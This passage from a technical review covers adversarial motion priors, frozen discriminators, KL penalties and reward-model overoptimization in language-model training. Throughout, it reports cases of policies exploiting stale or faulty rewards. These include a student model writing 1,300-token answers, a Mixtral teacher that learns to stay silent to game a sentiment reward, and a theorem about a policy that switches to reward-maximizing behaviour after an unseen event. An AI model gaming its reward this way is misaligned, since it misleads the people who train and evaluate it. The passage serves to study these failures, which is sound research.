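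Diwan and colleagues also tested how steady the rewards were. They froze walking policies after 2, 5 and 10 million samples, kept training the discriminator, and recorded the rewards over several runs of each frozen policy. The rewards varied widely, though less for the policies that had trained longer. Some of this variation may arise because the runs don't all contain the same movements. In a separate AMP run, the walking policy got visibly worse at 16 million samples before recovering.

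These tests probably make AMP look less stable than the original. In the paused-policy and retraining tests, the discriminator used a logarithmic loss instead of AMP's squared one. Diwan and colleagues also set the gradient penalty to 5, half the value Peng and colleagues used. They were testing AMP as a rival to their own method, which learns its reward from the recordings before the policy starts training. The finished policies were about equally good: both methods had an average pose error of 0.51 metres for walking, and AMP did better when it had only one clip to learn from. Diwan and colleagues say it is unclear why adversarial methods do so well despite these problems. They suggest that because the policy keeps changing, the discriminator may never separate its motion from the recordings perfectly.

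### What the remedies do and what they cost

The gradient penalty was the most important component in Peng and colleagues' ablations. It adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

(w_gp / 2) × average over recorded transitions of |∇D|²

Here ∇D is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to its input features, and w_gp is 10. A slope of 1 at a recorded transition therefore adds 5 to the loss, more than the 4 added by scoring that transition −1 instead of +1. The penalty keeps the score nearly level around the recordings. Without it, the score may keep rising past them, and the policy will overshoot. The penalty also makes perfect separation harder, because the score can't drop steeply between a recorded movement and a close imitation, so the imitation still earns some reward.

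Policies trained without the discriminator's gradient penalty fluctuated widely in performance and ended up with visible flaws in their motion. The penalty also made learning much faster for many skills. However, it makes the discriminator less sensitive, so the discriminator may overlook small but real differences. The penalty also applies only at recorded transitions, so it does little to constrain scores far from the data, where a policy can most easily exploit an outdated discriminator.

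A replay buffer adds the policy's past samples to the discriminator's training data. Peng and colleagues keep 100,000 transitions and collect 4,096 new ones per iteration, so the buffer covers about 24 iterations. They use it to keep the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch, though they didn't test AMP without it. The buffer should also reduce forgetting, but only over those 24 iterations, and a full run has tens of thousands.

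The buffer also adds lag, because only about 4 per cent of its contents come from the current policy. Suppose the policy suddenly switches to a single behaviour that makes up 1 per cent of the reference. An optimal discriminator trained on current samples would give that behaviour a reward of 0.02. One trained on the buffer would give it 0.35 at first, and the reward would take 24 iterations to fall to 0.02. Ma and colleagues' pool has the same drawback. In their example with A and B, suppose the policy already matches the reference but the past samples are split evenly. The discriminator still favours A by 0.77 and pushes the policy past the match. By their analysis, a pool improves the reward only if it removes more noise than it adds bias.

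AMP reduces lag by taking several discriminator steps for each policy step, but this takes more computing time and brings the discriminator closer to perfect separation. Smaller policy steps also give the discriminator time to catch up, but they make training take longer. Peng and colleagues used an objective that stops rewarding further change in an action's probability once it has moved by 2 per cent, whereas Diwan and colleagues set this limit at 20 per cent.

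Clipping the reward limits how much the policy can gain from a wrong score. AMP's style reward peaks at D = +1 and falls to zero by D = 3, so the policy gains nothing from a score extrapolated that far. However, a bad movement that scores exactly +1 still gets the full reward. Clipping also makes the reward zero at every score below −1, so the policy gets no signal there.

Gating addresses perfect separation by training the discriminator only when the policy's average score is above a threshold. Pausing below the threshold is fairly safe, since a policy with low scores isn't exploiting the discriminator much. However, an average can hide a rare exploit, and the threshold is another setting to tune. A later section describes the use of gating in music accompaniment.

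All of these remedies keep the discriminator in the training loop, which takes a lot of compute. Chi and colleagues needed about 30 hours on 16 high-end GPUs to train a 14-billion-parameter student with GAD. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the discriminator. It collects one answer per prompt from the untrained student, pairs it with the teacher's answer, and trains the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization. This makes the teacher's answer more likely relative to the student's old one, measured against a fixed reference model. The paper reports that this method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, trained ten times faster and needed 27 per cent less peak memory.

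The old answers in SODA go out of date just as they would for a frozen discriminator, and Chen and colleagues expect them to become less useful as the student moves away from its starting point. But the student never generates new answers to be scored, so training doesn't lead it to exploit errors in the score. For imitating a chat model, a snapshot seems to provide much of the benefit of continuous tracking. Doing without tracking would be harder in AMP, where the policy starts with random movements that have little to do with its later mistakes.

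### Reward models trained on preferences

A reward model trained on human preferences lags for the same reason. It learns from comparisons between texts that an earlier policy wrote, but the policy starts writing different texts as it trains against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers resemble the student with the frozen discriminator, because under weak KL penalties their predicted scores kept rising while readers liked their summaries less.

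The training program can label samples for a discriminator automatically because it tracks which ones came from the policy. The discriminator can therefore update at every step. A preference model needs people to compare new outputs, so developers tend to retrain it in rounds, and the policy can exploit its current errors until the next round. People also can't label an exploit before the policy has produced it. Ziegler and colleagues' mixed results with fresh labels suggest that the benefit of retraining also depends on the task.

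Even a perfect discriminator goes out of date as the policy changes, because its correct output depends on the policy. A reward model that predicted people's preferences perfectly would never need retraining, because which of two summaries people prefer doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. Old human comparisons therefore remain valid and can stay in the training set permanently, which protects the reward model from forgetting without the bias that old samples introduce into a discriminator.

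### Why an exact KL term has no lag

The program calculates the KL penalty on each text from the current policy's probabilities and those of the fixed reference model, so the penalty changes with the policy and nothing needs retraining. If the policy starts writing 1,300-token answers to which it assigns e^200 times the reference's probability, the very first one receives a penalty of 200β. A discriminator would first have to train on such answers. The average penalty over a batch has some sampling error, but the penalty on each text is exact. Some programs calculate the penalties at the start of a batch and then take several policy steps, so the penalties lag behind the policy until the next batch.

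The KL penalty won't discourage the policy from writing bad text if the reference model gives that text a high probability. This weakness doesn't get worse as the policy moves away from the reference, but a stale discriminator's errors tend to get worse.

A KL penalty can even make up for a discriminator's staleness, at least in theory. Suppose a discriminator was perfect for an old policy q_0 and then stayed frozen, so that its score is log(q/q_0), where q is the reference behaviour. Add a KL penalty that keeps the new policy near q_0. By the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, the result is

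π ∝ q_0 × (q / q_0)^(1/β)

At β = 1 this is exactly q, so the policy matches the reference even though the discriminator never updates. In the example with A and B, the policy would settle at 80 per cent A, compared with 98.5 per cent at β = 0.5 and nearly 100 per cent at smaller values. Chi and colleagues trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.001. Their algorithm rescales the rewards, so this value isn't directly comparable, but the penalty was evidently too weak to stop the student from exploiting the frozen discriminator.

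## Can a learned prior be frozen and reused without being exploited?

A learned prior can be frozen and reused if something else stops the policy from collapsing onto whatever the prior scores highest. A KL penalty includes an entropy term that prevents this. A frozen discriminator has no such term, so the policy must be limited in some other way.

Reusing a learned prior would save a lot of work. Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator for every AMP policy, and each run needed the motion clips again. A language-model developer, by contrast, can use the same frozen reference model for any number of runs. But researchers usually expect policies to exploit frozen discriminators, and Chi and colleagues' student did so with 1,300-token answers.

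### The part of the KL penalty that isn't frozen

With p for the policy's probabilities and q for the reference's, the KL penalty splits into two sums:

−KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log q − Σ p log p

The first sum, the average of log q over the policy's behaviour, is the frozen reference model's only contribution. The rest, −Σ p log p, is the policy's entropy, which is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and grows as the policy spreads its choices more evenly. If a behaviour becomes more common, its log p rises and its reward falls, even though the reference model hasn't changed.

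If a designer kept log q but dropped the entropy, the policy would maximize the average of a fixed score, and no mixture of behaviours can average more than its best member. Take the earlier reference that chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. A policy that copies it gets an average log q of −0.50, while one that always chooses A gets −0.22. The entropy adds 0.50 to the copy's score and nothing to the other policy's, so under the full KL penalty the copy scores higher, at 0 against −0.22.

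Adding a task reward doesn't restore the variety. In the earlier example with three behaviours, a policy trained on the task reward plus a frozen log q would always choose the first behaviour at equal weights, and always the second at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The KL-penalized policy uses both in each case. The policy trained on the frozen score still avoids the rare third behaviour, which stood for the vibrating gait. It would switch to that behaviour only if the task weight were about twelve times the style weight, which is roughly the ratio at which the behaviour makes up half of the KL-penalized policy. A perfect frozen log q therefore keeps a policy away from rare behaviour about as strongly as a KL penalty does, but the policy loses variety.

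With motion, maximizing log q can produce something worse than monotony, because the point of highest density may look nothing like a typical recording. Suppose the recordings vary along 100 independent, normally distributed features. Density is highest where every feature takes its average value, but a typical recording lies about ten standard deviations from that point, and its log-density is about 50 lower on average. A policy that maximizes log q would therefore move toward an average that hardly any recording comes near. Real motion data has a more complicated distribution, but there is the same risk of ending up with a bland or motionless average.

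Adding the entropy back is harder for a character than for a language model, whose log p takes almost no extra computation to obtain. AMP's policy network adds random variation of a fixed size to its joint targets, so the entropy of its actions is constant and a bonus for it would change nothing. The relevant entropy is that of the transitions over a whole run, which also depends on the physics and can't be computed from the network alone. A co-trained discriminator avoids this problem by estimating log q − log p directly.

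### What a frozen discriminator scores

A discriminator that has stopped training still contains a log p, but for a policy that no longer exists. If it was perfect for that old policy, p₀, the log-ratio reward from it is log(q/p₀). Averaged over the current policy, this equals

−KL(p ‖ q) + KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term pulls the policy toward the reference. The second rewards it for moving away from p₀, however natural p₀ was. During co-training, p₀ stays close to p, so the second term has little effect, but after freezing it grows as the policy moves away from p₀.

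A frozen log-ratio can be worse than a frozen log q. Suppose the reference does A 60 per cent of the time, B 39 per cent and C 1 per cent, while the old policy did A 70 per cent of the time, B 29.99 per cent and C 0.01 per cent. The frozen log-ratio scores are −0.15, 0.26 and 4.61, so the new policy ends up doing only C. A frozen log q would have led it to A, which is at least common in the recordings. AMP's bounded reward also leads to C, because the rewards for A, B and C are 0.71, 0.81 and 1.00.

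If the old policy had matched the reference perfectly, the frozen discriminator would give everything the same score, 0.75 in AMP's formula. So the better the first training run went, the less useful the discriminator is for the next one. The differences in score that remain reflect the first policy's particular mistakes. Peng and colleagues raise a version of this worry in the AMP paper. Their discriminator receives no information about the task, so in principle other policies could reuse it, but the policy samples it trains on all come from a character doing one task. They suggest training it on samples from many tasks instead.

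### Reusing the discriminator with a pretrained controller

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ASE*, did something close to that. Adversarial skill embeddings (ASE) train a low-level controller first and a separate high-level policy for each task afterwards. The low-level controller takes the body's state and a code z, a point on the surface of a sphere, and moves the joints. Its training reward has two parts:

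−log(1 − D) + β log q(z | s, s′)

The first part is a style reward from a discriminator trained alongside the controller, where D is the probability that a transition came from the recordings. The second part rewards the controller for giving each code its own recognizable movement. In this part, q is a network that predicts the code from the movement, and β is a weight.

The character was a humanoid with a sword and shield, the data was 187 clips lasting about 30 minutes, and the controller practised for the equivalent of ten years of simulated time. Peng, Guo and colleagues then froze both the controller and the discriminator. For each new task, a high-level policy chose a code six times a second, and its reward was

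0.9 × task reward − 0.1 × log(1 − D)

They report that this "largely eliminated" exploitation, because the low-level controller restricts what the character can do. This explanation fits the formulas above, since the high-level policy can't send arbitrary commands to the joints and so p can't move very far from p₀. The high-level policy also begins by choosing codes at random over the whole sphere, as in pretraining. The frozen discriminator is therefore nearly up to date when task training starts, much as a language model starts out as a copy of its reference. The spherical code space also matters, because in an unbounded one the high-level policy could choose extreme codes that the controller had rarely been trained on.

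The restriction reduces task performance somewhat. Policies trained from scratch, with no controller and no motion data, scored higher on four of the five tasks, often through frantic, unnatural movements. The gap was largest for running to a target location, where they scored 0.67 and ASE scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The skills helped on the fifth task, placing the tip of the sword at a target, where ASE scored 0.75 and the policies trained from scratch scored 0.56.

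There is less evidence about exploitation, only a video comparison between high-level policies trained with and without the frozen discriminator. Without it, the character jittered because the high-level policy kept switching codes. With it, the motion was much smoother. Peng, Guo and colleagues give no figures for naturalness. They also didn't test a frozen discriminator without the controller, or the controller with a discriminator that kept training, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection came from the controller. The small style weight might have helped, but the style reward has no upper limit. An unnatural movement that scored D = 0.99 would earn 0.46 per step, compared with 0.07 at D = 0.5, so the policy could still gain from exploiting the discriminator.

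Freezing the controller is not enough on its own to prevent exploitation. In the AMP paper, Peng and colleagues trained a low-level controller to track clips, froze it, and then trained high-level policies on the task reward alone. These policies learned faster than AMP and produced far more lifelike motion than policies trained without motion data. But they could choose codes unlike those seen in pretraining, which made the character move unnaturally. In ASE, a frozen discriminator seems to partly address this problem, but the low-level controller still sometimes produces jerks and overly energetic recoveries from falls, and it covers only part of the recorded behaviour.

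Later work has kept the two-stage design. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) also uses codes on a sphere, but builds its controller by distilling expert policies because adversarial training tends to drop behaviours. It uses a discriminator only to help keep the meaning of the codes consistent.

### Where the warning about frozen discriminators comes from

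Peng, Guo and colleagues write that policies in earlier work often exploited a fixed discriminator, but they cite only the AMP paper for this. That paper reports no experiment with a frozen discriminator, either in its ablations, which remove the gradient penalty and the velocity features, or in its appendices. Its comments on reuse are hopeful, apart from the concern about task dependence.

The two papers have the same first author, so the claim may well come from unpublished trials. The theory also predicts it, and Chi and colleagues' experiment with language models supports it. But for simulated characters, the citation gives no evidence of how quickly or how badly a policy exploits a frozen discriminator.

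### Energies learned before the policy

A generative model learns from the recordings alone, so its score approximates log q instead of log(q/p₀), where p₀ is the old policy. The score therefore doesn't reward moving away from p₀, but the policy being trained still tends to settle on the highest-scoring behaviour.

Diwan and colleagues' noise-conditioned energy-based annealed rewards (NEAR) work this way:

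1. The program adds random noise to recorded transitions, from very little to a great deal. The amount is σ.
2. An energy network learns to give each noisy transition a number whose slope points back toward the original. With enough data, this number approximates the log-density of the blurred recordings, up to a constant.
3. The network's weights are then frozen, and the policy trains on its scores.
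4. Policy training starts at the widest blur. When the average return has risen by a set percentage, the program moves to a narrower one, and it moves back if the return falls by as much.

The blur gives the policy a usable signal even when its motion is far from the recordings.

The annealing in the last step may do less than it appears to. The network doesn't take σ as an input. It gives each transition one energy, which the program divides by σ. Changing the noise level therefore multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. This can still affect learning, because the program passes the scores through a squashing function and because their balance against any task reward changes. In the experiments, annealing made no clear difference to walking or running. It lowered the pose error for a martial-arts crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94 metres, but the runs without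 annealing varied so widely that the gain is uncertain.

Diwan and colleagues trained each method five times on each motion. The next table gives the average pose error in metres (lower is better) and the spectral arc length, a measure of smoothness that should be close to the recording's value.

| Motion (number of clips) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, recording |
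|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

AMP had the lower pose error on four of the six motions, and NEAR was closer to the recording's smoothness on four. Both measures are needed, since on the mummy walk NEAR matched the recording's smoothness almost exactly but its poses were much further from the clip than AMP's. With so little data, a network can estimate a density only roughly, whereas AMP's discriminator only has to distinguish the clip from the policy's motions.

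When Diwan and colleagues added a task reward for reaching a target, NEAR had a higher return than AMP with both walking clips (2.75 against 2.23) and running clips (1.74 against −0.15). On a task that combined reaching and punching, AMP scored slightly higher (3.85 against 3.6), but NEAR's results varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

With the noise level fixed and no task reward, the pose error for walking was 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs. Adding a simple reward for moving forward and staying up reduced the error to 0.42 and the standard deviation to 0.02. The standard deviation also shrank for running and the crane pose. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the task reward stabilizes a reward that otherwise keeps changing, but the noise level wasn't changing in these runs. The results also fit the idea that a frozen score has several local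 maxima, in which case the task reward may determine which one the policy reaches.

NEAR policies also tended to get stuck when the data contained the same transitions in both directions. A character could presumably then rock back and forth between two poses, and every transition would look natural. This applies to AMP as well, but its co-trained discriminator would at least learn that the policy overuses those transitions, which NEAR's frozen network can't do. The return also often dropped when the noise level changed late in training, so freezing the weights didn't make the reward fully stable.

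### Diffusion models as priors

Mu and colleagues' score-matching motion priors (SMP), from 2025, use a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise added to a recorded motion. To score the policy's motion, SMP adds noise to it and uses the frozen network to predict that noise. A small error means the motion resembles the recordings. With suitable weights, the average error over noise levels gives an upper bound on −log q, up to a constant, so SMP also approximates a frozen log q. One model can serve many tasks without the original recordings. But the score doesn't penalize the policy for repeating itself, and motions that are unusually easy to predict, such as holding still, may score better than lively ones.

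*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness, which is that a general prior scores a motion the same way whatever the character has to do. This can push the policy toward the most frequent motions in the data. The paper's method learns a relevance score R(c, x) for each recorded motion x in each situation c, such as a distant target or an incoming ball. The score is learned from which motions turned out better than expected in the policy's own experience. The method then weights each recording in proportion to exp(αR), where α sets how sharply the weights differ.

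With SMP, the diffusion model stays frozen, and only a small add-on network trains on the reweighted recordings. The add-on's output adjusts the frozen model's noise prediction, and the reward is otherwise computed as before. With AMP, the base discriminator keeps training alongside the add-on. The policy can influence the reward in both cases, but with SMP only by shifting weight among recorded motions. An exploit can't enter the reference data, because the add-on never trains on the policy's motion as an example of what is natural. In effect, the frozen log q gets a different peak for each situation. This should help a character that has to run to a distant target and walk to a near one, though within each situation the score is still highest for a single motion.

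Mo and colleagues tested both versions on five tasks, including steering, dodging balls and dribbling. The version for AMP earned higher task returns than plain AMP on all five and learned faster on four. The version for SMP earned higher returns and learned faster than plain SMP on all five, though its gains were usually smaller. These comparisons measure task performance against each method's own baseline, not whether a frozen diffusion model produces more natural motion than AMP or is harder to exploit.

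### Refitting only the policy's side

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, don't freeze the reward. Their method refits it after every batch of runs and holds it fixed only during the policy update that follows. The score for a stretch of motion x has the form

S(x) = A_E(x) − ½ [A_P1(x) + A_P2(x)]

A_E is high when x is close to the recorded motions, and the two A_P terms are high when x is close to what the policy already does. All three come from optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total distance. Each has the form of a smoothed log-density, so S has much the same role as log q − log p. The A_P terms therefore serve the same purpose as the entropy in the KL penalty, and the reward needs refitting because they depend on the policy.

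A neural network learns S from sampled points. Flow matching trains the network's slope to point along straight paths from the policy's motions to matched recordings. Zou and colleagues also train the network directly on the values of S, because slopes alone don't determine the relative scores of two regions of motion with little data between them. NEAR's energy network learns only from slopes, so it could have this problem. If it rated one gait above another for no good reason, a policy trained to maximize the score would use the higher-rated gait.

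They also explain how a simpler transport reward can produce weak motion. It averages the recorded frames that could come next and rewards the policy for being close to the average. If the left leg is forward in one recording and the right leg is forward in another, the average has both legs near the middle. With two recordings at −a and +a, this reward peaks at 0, halfway between them. A_E avoids that when its smoothing is narrow enough to give it a dip at 0.

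The test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, seven seconds of recorded walking and no reward for speed. After 50 million steps, the robot walked at 0.73 metres per second when runs started from recorded poses, but at 0.34 when they started from a fixed standing pose. From the standing pose, it fell in 129 of 1,024 test episodes, compared with 243 for a version without the path training. All these figures come from a single training seed, so the differences could partly be luck.

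The recordings on A_E's side never change and can be reused for any number of policies, like the reference model in a KL penalty. The fitted reward can't be reused this way, because freezing it at the end of training and giving it to a new policy would again mean scoring that policy against the behavior of an old one.

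## What does the KL penalty achieve in language-model training, and where does it fail?

A KL penalty keeps a language model's outputs varied and discourages texts that the reference model would rarely write. It doesn't correct a faulty reward, and a policy can sometimes exploit reward errors while its KL divergence from the reference model is still small. Since 2025, some developers have dropped the penalty when training models to reason, because a program that checks answers can replace the learned reward model. This change weakens one reason for the penalty, but in several experiments models trained without it lost general skills or became unstable.

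### The reference as a prior

A policy maximizes expected reward by always writing the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. People don't want a model that only ever writes one reply, even if that reply is the best one.

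The best policy under a KL penalty is the exponential tilt of the reference, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian posterior. The reference π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the posterior is their product, scaled to sum to one. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the evidence is B's extra point of reward, which raises its share from 10 to 23 per cent at β = 1.

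If π* is the posterior and Z is the constant that scales it, then

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the left side brings π as close as possible to π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole run.

This separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Reinforcement learning is one method, and sampling from the reference and discarding unacceptable texts is another, which needs no training. Korbak and colleagues also cite a method that minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π). This method isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning but gives comparable results. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, rather than because it maximizes reward. That conclusion seems a little strong, since the reward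 still defines the target.

Korbak and colleagues also note that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why average reward tends to grow during training in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilt formula does predict this if the rewards of the reference policy's texts are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of s, the tilt raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2 KL). For example, the gain is two standard deviations at 2 nats and four at 8 nats. A partly trained policy needn't lie on this curve, but the match suggests that the Bayesian account explains more than they claimed.

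The Bayesian account is weak because it treats the reward as sound evidence. If a reward model overrates some texts, the posterior gives them too much probability, even though the update itself is correct.

### The penalty as an opponent

A second account deals with faulty rewards directly. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL-regularized policy is the best one in a game against an imaginary opponent who alters the reward. The opponent subtracts Δr(x) from the reward of each text x, subject to

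Σ π_ref(x) exp(Δr(x)/β) ≤ 1

(Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) Leaving every reward alone already uses up the limit, so the opponent can lower some rewards only by raising others. The most harmful choice against a policy π is

Δr(x) = β log [π(x) / π_ref(x)]

Averaged over the policy's texts, this is exactly the KL penalty. A policy that maximizes the regularized objective therefore has the best worst-case reward.

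In the example with A and B at β = 1, the opponent lowers B's reward from 1 to 0.16 and raises A's from 0 to 0.16. Both answers then earn the same reward, so the policy can't gain by changing how often it gives each one. A policy that always answers B does much worse, because the opponent can lower B's reward by up to log 10, to −1.3.

The opponent can lower a text's reward by at most β log(1/π_ref(x)). At β = 0.1, the limit is 0.23 points for a text with a reference probability of one in ten, and 15 points for one with a probability of e^−150. The KL penalty therefore protects against larger errors on rarer texts, which is sensible because a reward model has probably seen few texts like them. But a real reward model's errors can exceed these limits.

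This game closely resembles the one between a policy and a discriminator. The opponent chooses Δr to maximize

average over policy of Δr − β × average over reference of [exp(Δr/β) − 1]

A discriminator learns to score samples from the policy and the reference differently. In the worst case, an adversary subtracts β log t from the reward, where t is the density ratio of the policy to the reference. This is the same as adding the log-ratio style reward with weight β. An inaccurate discriminator doesn't find this worst case, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds.

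The result of Brekelmans and colleagues applies to any convex regularizer, including the divergence behind AMP's style reward. With that divergence, the opponent can lower the reward by at most w_S, however rare the behaviour is in the reference. AMP's style reward therefore protects much less against a badly wrong task reward than a KL penalty does.

### Overoptimization at a given distance

Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers got worse when they moved too far from the reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of decline systematically. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of texts and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.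 They then trained policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

d (a − b log d)

for reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants. The score rises at first, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger policies gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same divergence.

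Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues separately varied the penalty for a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it. The penalty therefore widened the gap between measured and true reward without guiding the policy toward better texts. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping an unpenalized run early.

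Early stopping can still be valuable. A penalized run levels off at a certain divergence, whereas an unpenalized run has to be stopped at the right moment, although choosing β also requires some knowledge of where the peak is. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested the penalty with only one pair of model sizes. The gold score is also a poor measure of variety, the benefit that Korbak and colleagues emphasize.

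Overoptimization also occurs in methods like direct preference optimization, which train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score and found that the earlier formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in the true score and may have made it worse.

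### Rewards with heavy tails

If a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the errors must have been of another kind. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses one possibility, that a few texts have enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference.

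The proof constructs such a policy. Let F(t) be the reference's probability of a text with a reward above t.

1. Choose a gain c, as large as you like, and a much larger threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of texts with rewards above t from F(t) to c/t. Keep the relative probabilities the same within the texts above t and within those below it.
3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the texts now earns at least t.
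4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/F(t)).
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t. As t increases, the divergence therefore shrinks to zero while the gain stays at c or above.

Suppose F(t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy gains at least 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the reference policy. With a threshold of 100,000, the divergence is only 0.002 nats. If F(t) were e^−t instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

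Kwa and colleagues then prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly. The policy's proxy reward can therefore be as high as you like while its texts are no better than the reference's. The Bayesian account also fails, because Z is infinite for every β and so the posterior does not exist.

This shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but the best one scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model gave it a log-probability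 of about −1,340. Writing it 1 per cent of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by about 0.02 points.

Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization seen so far. Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors are harmless in the long run if independent of quality, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality. The features that earn undeserved reward would then also tend to make a text worse, and a KL penalty can't separate the two effects.

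A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. The checkers used in reasoning training give bounded rewards because they score each answer as either right or wrong. But bounding a reward can cause other errors. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same reward for every loss past the clipping threshold, so it would have no incentive to avoid the largest ones.

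### An imperfect imitator

A reference model usually imitates human writers, and a policy can stay close to it while doing things the writers never would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, start from the fact that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a person never does X, while the imitator does it one time in a thousand. The person's divergence from the imitator, which imitation training reduces, is only 0.001 nats. A policy that always does X has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

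An imitator should assign some probability to such behaviour, because its training data don't settle what the person would do in a new situation. The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that includes every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another under which the person behaves identically until some event E and then does whatever maximizes the reward. If E has never happened, both fit the data equally well. The second program is longer only by the length needed to describe E, the reward and a search for a good policy. If that takes 100 bits, a policy that makes this switch incurs a total KL penalty of at most about 69 nats from then on, however long it runs. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

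Cohen and colleagues tested a small version of this with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher, and a classifier rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Unmodified Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy. An ordinary KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β was hard to tune, because the policy either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never started learning. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation.

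With a KL limit of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty exchange counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short replies let the policy fit more exchanges into the 256 tokens of a conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because more silence is likely under Mixtral after several silent turns. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the 10-nat policy's in 85 per cent of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 89 per cent.

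Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the policy was probably further from human teachers than from Mixtral. They also found that longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies. A low KL divergence per token therefore gives little assurance that the policy will behave well in a long conversation.

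The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple in general, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to whether it maximizes this reward. A silent teacher is also very different from the dangerous behaviour that motivates the paper.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. If one of the hypotheses is correct, an action the person would never take gets zero probability, and the KL penalty rules it out. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the policy asks a human for help. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build such a reference in practice. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on an ensemble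 where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Why some reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Training on human preferences still typically uses the penalty, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Practice varies more in reasoning training, where a program checks whether the final answer is correct. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training models to write long chains of reasoning, removes the KL term. The stated reason is that preference training aims to change a model without moving it far, whereas a model that learns long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. DAPO also avoids the errors of a learned reward model by giving a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

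According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), other recent work drops the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. But group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the dominant algorithm for this kind of training and the one used to train DeepSeek-R1, includes it.

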